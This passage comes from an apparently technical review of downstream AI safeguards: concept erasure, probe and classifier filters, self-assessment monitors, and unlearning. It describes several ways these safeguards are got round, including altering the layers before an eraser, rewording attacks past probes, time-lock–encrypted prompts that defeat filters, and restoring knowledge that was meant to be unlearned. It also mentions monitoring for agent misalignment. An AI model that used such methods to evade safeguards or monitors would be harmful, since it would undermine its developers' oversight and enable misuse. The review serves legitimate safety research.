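Adding a single layer is attractive as a safety measure because it needs no retraining. Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, put one at the end of several open language models. The layer whitens the model's last vector, rotates it so that directions typical of harmful answers line up with single coordinates, sets those coordinates to zero, then undoes the rotation and whitening. The directions come from the most prominent patterns in sample answers, not from covariance with a label, so LEACE's proof doesn't cover this method.

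Belo and colleagues measured how often a model rated a harmful answer as more likely than a harmless answer to the same question. For the base version of Llama 3, removing 20 directions cut this from 78 to 45 per cent of cases, but it also made the model about half as good at predicting harmless answers, by the standard measure. For the version trained to refuse, removing five directions lowered the figure from 22 to 20 per cent, while removing 20 raised it to 25 per cent. Three versions of Gemma 2 could hardly predict text after the layer removed five directions.

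### Erasers for nonlinear readers

One extension is to compute many nonlinear features from z and make their averages equal. Several methods do this with kernels, functions that compare two vectors as if each had been expanded into a very long list of features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this guards only against readers that are linear in those features. A reader that is nonlinear in them can still succeed, as the absolute value did in the four-vector example.

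Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, is designed to make the output r(z) independent of the concept c. The two are independent when no function of one correlates with any function of the other. HSIC adds up the squares of such correlations over a rich family of smooth functions, and for suitable kernels it is zero only under independence. Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which lowers the HSIC between its output and the concept and is also trained to preserve the other information. Akbari and colleagues tested it on vectors from the language encoder BERT by measuring how well the best of several nonlinear classifiers could still recover the concept. Accuracy was close to chance after Obliviator, compared with 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best of the earlier methods.

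Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also used a linear projection but chose it differently. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a subspace in which the whole distribution of vectors is the same with and without the concept, and discards everything outside it. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. The method works better after LEACE has removed the strong linear signal. They tested it on vectors for about 400,000 web biographies, labelled by gender and by 28 professions. Before erasure, a nonlinear classifier could identify gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy and profession with 80 per cent. With 150 of 768 dimensions left, accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent for gender, not far above the 53.5 per cent from always guessing the more common gender, and to 65.5 per cent for profession. A projection can discard most of the dimensions and still not fully remove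 a concept that the encoder represents nonlinearly. On a set of tweets, LEOPARD kept only 15 dimensions, yet a classifier could still identify the writer's dialect with 57 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns the original representation into an erased vector, and the decoder learns to rebuild the original from that vector plus the concept label. Because the decoder is given the label, the erased vector doesn't need to contain it. The training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the statistical dependence between the erased vector and the concept, measured by HSIC.

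On the same biographies, this method retained more than the others for about the same leakage. The figures for Obliviator are from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

| Eraser, on BERT vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
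| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Reconstruction plus independence | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Simai and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much other content survives erasure. Suppose the original representation is a function of the concept c and some other content u, that different pairs always give different vectors, and that u and c are independent. If the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased vector is independent of c, then the erased vector retains all of u, and no other vector independent of c could retain more. The theorem assumes that the erased vector is independent of c, so it doesn't show that training removes the concept. Training lowers an estimate of HSIC on a finite sample and may stop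 before reaching independence. The evidence that the concept is gone is therefore still that the probes they trained could not detect it.

The decoder can also take an erased vector and a different label, and produce the representation the input would have had with that label. The researchers use this to make a language model's text less toxic, but they acknowledge that the same decoder could steer a model towards undesirable behaviour. It would be wise to keep the decoder private when deploying this kind of eraser.

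### When erasure can be perfect

Erasure is perfect when I(c; r(z)) = 0. A layer that always outputs the same vector achieves this, so the useful question is how much of z can survive. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), give the bound

I(z; r(z)) ≤ H(z | c)

where H(z | c) is the uncertainty about z that remains once the concept is known. At best, then, erasure loses exactly the information that z carried about the concept.

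They argue that reaching this bound requires a particular kind of data. Suppose the concept is absent for vectors A and B and present for vectors C and D, and the two vectors in each group are equally common. A layer can send A and C to one output and B and D to another. Both outputs are then equally likely in each group, so the output carries no information about the concept, but it still distinguishes A from B and C from D. This works because the two groups have the same list of probabilities, regardless of order.

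If C makes up 90 per cent of its group and D only 10, the layer has to randomise. It can send C to the first output five times in nine and to the second otherwise, and always send D to the second. Both outputs are then equally common in both groups, so erasure is still perfect, but the second output can now come from either C or D.

The result assumes a finite number of possible vectors, none of which occurs both with and without the concept. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues defend the finite number for word embeddings on the grounds that a language has a limited number of words. Their method also requires knowing how common each vector is. On synthetic data, where these probabilities were known, their layer erased the concept completely, and it reached the bound when the groups had matching probabilities. On word vectors and embeddings of online comments, they had to estimate the probabilities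 and could report only that their layer leaked less of the concept than rival methods. A prompt for an image generator can be any sentence, so the possible vectors can't all be listed.

### What independence costs

The erased vector usually has to serve some task, and the task may be related to the concept. Let y be the task label. If r(z) is independent of c, the chain rule for information gives

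I(y; r(z)) ≤ I(y, c; r(z)) = I(c; r(z)) + I(y; r(z) | c) ≤ H(y | c)

because the term I(c; r(z)) is zero. The output can carry no more information about the task than the uncertainty about the task that remains once the concept is known.

Take a task and a concept that are each present half the time and agree on 90 per cent of inputs. Before erasure, z may contain the full 1 bit about the task. Afterwards the ceiling is

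H(y | c) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bit

No layer reaches even that. Independence requires each output to be equally common with and without the concept. When the concept is present, y is 0 on only a tenth of inputs, so the layer can reliably output "0" on at most a tenth of all inputs. By the same reasoning, it can reliably output "1" on at most another tenth. On the other 80 per cent, its output must carry no information about y. The layer therefore preserves at most 0.2 bit about y, and the best guess at y is right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent before erasure.

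These limits do not depend on how the layer works. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study the same trade-off for every possible representation. They prove that the achievable combinations of task information and concept information form a convex region, because a layer can apply one of two transformations at random. If full independence would remove too much task information, a developer can therefore keep some of it by letting some concept information through.

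When the task and the concept are unrelated, H(y | c) equals H(y), and the bound allows erasure without any loss on the task. Any loss then comes from the encoder or the erasure method. Much of the loss on the biographies seems to come from these sources. With vectors from DeepSeek's seven-billion-weight language model, and with the profession labels available during erasure, Akbari and colleagues reduced gender prediction to near chance while only mildly harming profession prediction. They suggest that stronger models keep the two kinds of information better separated. In another experiment, they strengthened the association between the concept and the task by changing how many tweets in each dialect were happy or sad, and erasure then harmed the task more. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence, but the bound also gives reason to expect it.

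### A reader who knows the task

Even if r(z) is perfectly independent of a concept c, combining r(z) with other information can reveal c. For example, if c and y are independent fair coin tosses, and r(z) is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, then r(z) alone gives no information about c, but r(z) and y together determine it. An image generator reads one vector for each token of the prompt, so making each vector separately independent of a concept would not be enough, because two vectors together could still reveal it.

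He and colleagues show that such leakage is unavoidable when the task and the concept are associated. Suppose that among inputs with the same task label, the average erased vector is the same with and without the concept. Call these averages m₀ for y = 0 and m₁ for y = 1, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of inputs with y = 1 when the concept is present and when it is absent. The overall averages with and without the concept are then

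m₀ + π₁(m₁ − m₀) and m₀ + π₀(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes these two means equal. If π₁ and π₀ differ, this requires m₁ = m₀, and then a linear probe can no longer do the task. So if linear probes can still do the task from the vector but can't recover the concept over the whole population, they must be able to recover it within at least one task class.

In the chest X-ray data, 88 per cent of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of images without one. After LEACE, the vectors still contained information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provided. A reader with both the vector and the diagnosis scored 0.771 at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, where 0.5 would mean no leakage. A custodian who tested only readers without the diagnosis might have missed this, because those readers scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from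 the diagnosis alone.

LEACE also lowered a linear probe's score on the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's score fell by only 0.021. The loss was mainly in linear probes, which are also the only ones LEACE prevents from detecting the tube. With a variant by He and colleagues, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis, the linear probe scored 0.865 and the leakage within diagnoses was almost unchanged, at 0.767. The variant suits the hospital better, though it doesn't hide the tube from a neural network either.

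### When the layers before the eraser change

Everything so far takes the encoder as fixed. Sharma and Khattar (2026), in *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, asked what happens when an attacker leaves the erasure layer untouched but can change the layers before it. They consider an affine eraser with matrix A, followed by linear classifiers from some permitted set H. Their theorem is that changed earlier layers can carry the concept through the eraser to one of these classifiers if and only if

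P_H A ≠ 0

where P_H is the projection onto the directions that classifiers in H can read. In words, the eraser must pass on at least one direction that a permitted classifier can see. If every linear classifier is permitted, the condition is simply that A is not zero.

In the four-vector example, LEACE removes movement along (1, 2) but leaves movement along (1, −2) unchanged. There, g(z) = z₁/2 + z₂/4 is 2 for both vectors with the concept, and −1 and −3 for the two without it. If the earlier layers add 2g(z) times (1, −2) to z, the first number in the eraser's output becomes 7 and 1 with the concept, and −2 and −6 without it, so a linear probe can read the concept from the sign. The eraser itself hasn't changed, but it was fitted to vectors that the earlier layers no longer produce.

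An attacker with the weights could delete the eraser or read z directly. Sharma and Khattar exclude both attacks to see how little it takes to get around the eraser when it stays in place. They used six pairs of classes, such as cat against dog, from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. An image encoder produced 512 numbers for each photo, and LEACE erased the difference between the two classes, which left 511 directions available. With the encoder unchanged, a linear classifier was right 50 to 51 per cent of the time. With a large enough change to the encoder, it matched the accuracy of a score computed before the eraser, 87 to 100 per cent depending on the pair. The change could also be chosen to keep an existing classifier's scores for the other eight classes the same, up to rounding.

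They then measured how much the vectors had to change for the attack to work with only eight labelled photos, plus 2,000 unlabelled ones to set the size of the change. When the change was 10 per cent of the vectors' average length, accuracy was 79.8 per cent. Before the eraser was applied, eight photos had given a higher score than guessing, and the attack recovered 0.912 of that advantage. This figure pools 30 runs, of which 20 recovered more than 0.90. All 30 did so only when the change reached 50 per cent. At 2.5 per cent the recovery was 0.52, and at 1 per cent it was 0.25. A tight limit on how far the vectors may move would therefore weaken this attack, but nothing in a published model can enforce such a limit.

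Ordinary fine-tuning also defeated the eraser. The researchers retrained the encoder's last block with the eraser in place, and after ten steps the system told the two classes apart with 91.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.5 per cent without an eraser. When they reset the block to random weights first, accuracy after ten steps was only 79.4 per cent, so the pretrained features do help an attacker. The experiment included no encoder pretrained without the two classes, so it doesn't separate knowledge of those classes from general visual skill. Adding such an encoder would test whether filtering the data works better.

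The checks on LEACE itself show that a weak probe can miss traces of an erased concept. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, by gradient descent, scored about 51 per cent on the erased vectors. One computed directly from a formula scored 83 to 96 per cent on the same vectors when both it and the eraser used single-precision arithmetic. Rounding had left a tiny trace of the concept in the direction that LEACE should have emptied, and the formula-based classifier could amplify it. In double precision, the trace disappeared and the score fell to 51 per cent. On photos not used to fit the eraser, the score was still 58.5 to 59.8 per cent.

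Sharma and Khattar list several limits. The six pairs share classes, the models classify images rather than generate them, and the experiments use no harmful material. The theorem covers only a fixed affine layer. A layer that adds noise, clips its input or is nonlinear might resist, and so might an eraser that the developer refits after every change to the encoder.

### What an erasure certificate covers

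Sharma and Khattar prefer "guarded under the evaluated attacker class" to "removed". A full certificate would also name the vector, the fitting data, the encoder version, and any other information the reader is assumed to lack.

How much protection erasure gives depends on who controls the encoder. When a company runs the model and users can only send prompts, the users cannot read z or alter the layers that produce it. The eraser then has to keep the company's own downstream network from recovering the concept. LEACE gives no assurance of this because that network is nonlinear. A nonlinear eraser may give some assurance, as long as strong probes fail to recover the concept on new data and erasure doesn't harm the task too much.

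With hosted fine-tuning, the company can freeze both the encoder and the eraser and train only the layers after them. If r(z) is truly independent of the concept, customers cannot recover the concept from r(z) by training, though they may be able to teach the later layers to produce it. If their training also changes the layers before an affine eraser, the certificate no longer applies.

For a published model, an erasure certificate says very little about safety, because anyone who downloads the model can read z instead.

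## Filters that read the frozen representation

Filters are the best case for adding safety downstream. A filter reads the harmful concept from the frozen representation and leaves it in place, so it can use the traces that an erasure layer fails to remove. A developer can detect a harmful request with a small classifier and very little extra computation because the encoder encodes the harmful concept, which is also the premise of the argument against downstream safety. If the system then refuses the request, the concept's presence in the weights makes no difference to that user.

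### How the Stable Diffusion safety checker decides

Stable Diffusion's safety checker works on the finished image. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its rule from the published code. The checker passes the image through the image half of CLIP, the model whose text half reads the prompt, and gets a vector v of 768 numbers. It then compares v with 17 stored vectors, one for each unwanted concept c, by cosine similarity:

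cos(v, c) = v·c / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker blacks out the image.

Three more stored vectors represent depictions of children. When an image is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. An image that scores 0.185 against a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass, but the checker blocks it if it also appears to show a child.

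The stored vectors are CLIP's representations of short phrases such as "explicit content". CLIP learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a phrase's vector can be used to detect pictures that match the phrase. The developers therefore did not have to train a classifier on examples of what they wanted to block. The phrases can detect nudity only because CLIP had already learned what it looks like.

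The developers published the vectors without the phrases. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly by running a long list of words through CLIP and looking for matches. All the concepts were sexual, which explained why the checker let violence and gore through. If CLIP represents violence well, adding a few phrases to the checker's list would fix this.

Other faults come from the representation. One vector describes the whole picture, so a small explicit part of a busy scene may not move it far enough to trigger the checker. For one prompt of this kind, about half the explicit images passed. Rando and colleagues suggest checking parts of an image separately. The checker also blocked harmless pictures, rejecting 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit but none of Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz doing the same. CLIP apparently puts pictures of Trump close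 to the phrase "nsfw".

Filters that read the prompt make similar mistakes. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) trained a linear classifier on a frozen text encoder's vectors to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones. It caught 94.5 per cent of unsafe terms that were not in its training data, and wrongly flagged 3.4 per cent of ordinary terms. But it flagged 27 per cent of harmless terms on related subjects, such as combat sports and medical emergencies.

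Park and colleagues also tried deleting the directions that unsafe terms occupy. Terms from seven categories spread over the equivalent of about 187 directions, and the more of these they deleted, the more they distorted nearby harmless terms. A filter will refuse some harmless prompts, but it passes the rest to the generator unaltered.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe on a language model scores every token, but the filter has to make one decision about the whole conversation, so how the developer combines the scores matters a great deal. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect cyberattack requests on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made these prompts by surrounding a short request with entire code repositories.

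| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over the whole prompt lets harmless code dilute the signal from one harmful sentence. Taking the highest value avoids this, but some harmless passage in a very long prompt is then more likely to exceed the threshold. The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to weight most within a ten-token window. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much.

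A probe that watches a reply as the model writes it has a further difficulty. The training labels describe whole exchanges, so the innocent opening of a conversation that later turns harmful has the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving the training penalty at token t the weight

w_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ_u exp(s_u/τ)

where s_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight. It can therefore call the opening harmless without penalty, as long as it reacts when the harmful part arrives. In a harmless conversation the same rule punishes confident false alarms most.

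By one estimate, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations, some 20,000 times as many.

### How many flags are correct

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong about most of what it flags. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

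πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Google's selected probe caught 91.4 per cent of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would include 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. The probe would flag about 91 of the attacks and 6,999 of the harmless prompts. Only about 1.3 per cent of its flags would be correct, and a system that refused every flagged prompt would turn away about 77 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped.

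This is why companies use a probe mainly to choose which exchanges to examine more closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same test prompts, caught the same share of short attacks but wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of ordinary prompts. If Flash reviewed the 7,090 prompts the probe flagged, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would flag about 84 attacks and 21 harmless prompts. Four out of five of its flags would be correct, and it would have read less than 1 per cent of the traffic.

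The assumption that the probe and Flash make errors independently is too generous. The probe flags 6.7 per cent of harmless questions about security and Flash flags 14 per cent, and many of these are probably the same questions. Still, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores than two separate classifiers did, so adding a probe to a classifier helps more than adding a second classifier.

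Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash, a language model. When about 8 per cent of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### What developers run in production

Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage design for Anthropic in which a probe passes some exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal.

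Paid testers also tried to get the guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers made roughly 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one such attack, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack got answers to all eight questions.

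An older system, which judged prompts and replies separately, had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average and, if attempts were independent, one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that the new system is harder to beat than the old one, but much better evidence that both are hard to beat for people who can only send prompts. Experts working outside the bounty programme did fully break an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

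Google's published tests give less reason to trust its cyberattack probes for Gemini against determined attackers. When another language model reworded each attack once to disguise it, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of the reworded attacks and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

Google's result probably differs from Anthropic's partly because the subjects differ. Requests to attack a computer system closely resemble requests to defend one, while few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed weapons instructions. Google also chose its thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

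Anthropic has since added a monitor that uses the whole model as the reader. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how the system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. The instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. Because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory, the assessment requires only a few extra tokens.

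On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both miss. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, and they expect it to improve with each model. This would help downstream safety, because the abilities that make a new model more dangerous would also make it better at recognising dangerous requests.

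Companies also monitor their own AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that uses activation probes first, then a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers reading activations more urgent than before because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more.

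Some of Anthropic's production monitors already rely on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general and calls the limits of many techniques "poorly understood".

### An impossibility result for filters outside the model

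Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model. The filter's developer may query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations when it decides. The filter must let through nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones, so it cannot refuse everything.

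The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long series of steps, however many computers they have. The usual example is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start from r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. Someone who knows them can shorten the exponent first. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The creator of the puzzle can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. With primes hundreds of digits long and a huge t, the gap becomes enormous.

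In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the randomness used to generate an innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the encrypted text from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

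The theorem shows that such models exist, but it does not show that any particular chatbot is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in a contrived way, though they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They also prove versions that defeat slower and more powerful filters, but in those versions the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has published a key that the attacker uses.

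Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run longer than the model. It relies on a standard of harm that can be applied only by solving a time-lock puzzle. Such a standard might fit a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later, but the theorem has little bearing on weapons instructions, which an expert can recognise by reading them.

Activation probes fall outside the main theorem because they read the model's internals. The model in the proof has to decrypt the request before it can act on it, and from then on the request must be somewhere in its activations. The model has already solved the puzzle, so the probe doesn't need time to solve it. The probe might still fail to recognise the request, and a hostile designer could presumably disguise it inside the network too. But Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's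 internals, which is an argument for this kind of filter.

A filter can also be useful without stopping every attack. If it stops most of them, it raises Q, the number of attempts needed in Creţu and colleagues' formula. Successful attacks may also be less useful, because disguising requests and replies to get past the filter can make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises, which lowered the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. Failed attempts may alert the company, which can then retrain the filter or close the account.

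Rathi and Radford object that such classifiers are easy to get past. The evidence supports this for Google's cyberattack probes, which were defeated by one automatic rewording in two cases out of five, but not for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, where the one serious success at getting past them took 30 hours of work.

### Who controls the deployment

These results all assume that the company runs the filter. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of current practice, accordingly classifies monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards, and data filtering and post-training as model-level ones.

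When the weights are public, an attacker can leave out the filter, however accurate it is, without a clever prompt or any training. Both t₁ and Q are therefore as low as if the filter had never existed.

The last premise of the argument against downstream safety is that an easily undone safeguard does not make a system safe. For filters on open-weight models, this premise applies fully to anyone determined to misuse the model. A filter still has some value for other people, and a company that builds a product on the model can keep the filter running on its own servers.

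For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the premise may be true but doesn't apply, because users can't undo the filter. They can only evade it, and it remains in place for the next request. The argument therefore fails for these users, unless evasion is so easy and reliable that it has the same effect as undoing the filter. How easy and reliable evasion is depends on the filter and the subject, and developers have to keep measuring it as attackers learn.

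Hosted fine-tuning weakens this protection somewhat, because it can shift the model's activations away from those the probe was trained on. Sharma and Khattar got a concept past a fixed erasure layer by changing the layers before it, and similar changes might hide a concept from a fixed probe. The company would have to test or retrain the probe for every customer's copy, or rely on a separate classifier that reads the text. The protection also depends on the company keeping the weights private, since someone who stole them could run the model without any filter.

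Rando and colleagues concluded that removing sensitive images from Stable Diffusion's training data would probably have prevented misuse much better than any output filter. A developer whose model has already learned from such images can still try to change the weights so that the safeguard is part of the file people download.

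## Refusal training and unlearning in language models

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model's weights, so someone who downloads the model has to undo the change. Undoing it may be easy if the training only suppressed the harmful knowledge, and should be much harder if the training removed it.

### What fine-tuning does to an existing skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied networks small enough to analyse in detail. They examined whether fine-tuning deletes a skill, makes the network rely more on another one, or leaves the skill in place and adds a small correction on top, which they called a wrapper.

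In one experiment, a network learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, training almost entirely on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a. The network learned to count a and add one. It then did badly when asked to count a's, but a linear probe could still read the number of a's from its layers, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill.

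The same group trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12 per cent of its stories. When the researchers trained it on twists again, the share rose to 56 per cent within 30 steps. A control model pretrained without twists also started at 12 per cent, but reached only 31 per cent after 30 steps and 44 per cent after 300. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. The training loss is more reliable evidence of the same gap, and the control's loss never fell as low as that of the models pretrained on twists.

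Fine-tuning doesn't always put its changes in a few neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic language in a medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Part of each layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming activation vector and each kᵢ and vᵢ are a pair of learned vectors, a key and a value. There are 4,096 pairs per layer. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the activations. Some of the values make insults and obscenities more likely as the next word.

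Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of refusal training that makes a preferred reply more likely and a rejected one less likely. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic language. The toxic keys and values hardly changed, but tiny changes throughout the earlier layers shifted x so that it matched the toxic keys less often. If x·k falls from 2 to −1, for example, GPT-2's function σ returns about −0.16 instead of 1.95, and the toxic value has little effect. When the researchers made seven of the toxic keys ten times as long, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

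Both studies are old, and their networks were tiny by today's standards. Jain's group also found that a higher learning rate sometimes altered the underlying computation. Studies of models with 7 to 14 billion weights are less detailed about mechanism, but most find that the knowledge survives. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting between 0.9 and 2.4 per cent of an unlearned model's weights restored at least ten percentage points of its accuracy on the subject it was meant to forget.

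Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested which words in a question a model's answer depended on by removing one word at a time and measuring how much less likely the answer became. After unlearning, models relied on the same words as before in 70 per cent of cases for questions about news stories that they could still answer, and in 35 per cent for those they had forgotten. They conclude that unlearning works by breaking the link between these words and the answer. The evidence is weaker for questions about hazardous biology, where the two figures were 24 and 18 per cent.

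### Three methods of unlearning

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text, one covering what the model should forget and one covering what it should retain. A developer might use papers on dangerous pathogens for the first and papers on general biology for the second.

The most direct method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises the loss on forget texts. Because this alone would soon ruin the model, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on retain texts and minimise

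L = −L_forget + α L_retain

where α sets the weight of the retain texts. This combination is called gradient difference. Since −log p has no upper limit, the first term always rewards making the forget texts even less likely, including the common words in them. Zhang, Qian and colleagues blame this for the collapse that often follows, in which a model answers every question with nonsense.

A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates against an unwanted reply as that reply becomes less likely. In the simplest setting, it multiplies each update by r/(1 + r), where r is the reply's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 once the reply is a hundred times less likely.

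The second method, RMU, works on activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. It includes 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The developer picks a layer, a random vector u and a scale c, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, and trains a few layers to minimise

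L = α E‖h_new − c·u‖² + E‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here h_new is a token's activation vector at the chosen layer in the model being trained, and h_old is the corresponding vector in the frozen copy. The first average runs over forget texts and pushes every activation towards the same meaningless vector. The second runs over retain texts and keeps their activations close to those in the frozen copy.

Circuit breaking, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), also leaves activations on harmless text where they were. On harmful replies it minimises

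max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

which is zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one or points further away. If h_old is (3, 4), for instance, (4, −3) will do, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The later layers then receive a vector they never learned to use, and the reply falls apart. The paper observes that activations often become much longer when this happens, so a developer can tell from inside the model that the circuit breaker has been triggered.

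Neither objective requires removing the facts from the weights. A 90-degree rotation can be reversed, so h_new can contain all the information in h_old. If RMU worked perfectly, it would destroy the information at its chosen layer, because every forget text would produce the same vector there, but it leaves most of the network's weights unchanged. Both methods also need the network to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, because they treat the two differently. The result is like a filter built into the weights that scrambles the model's activations when it detects a forbidden subject.

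### How well unlearning holds up against prompts

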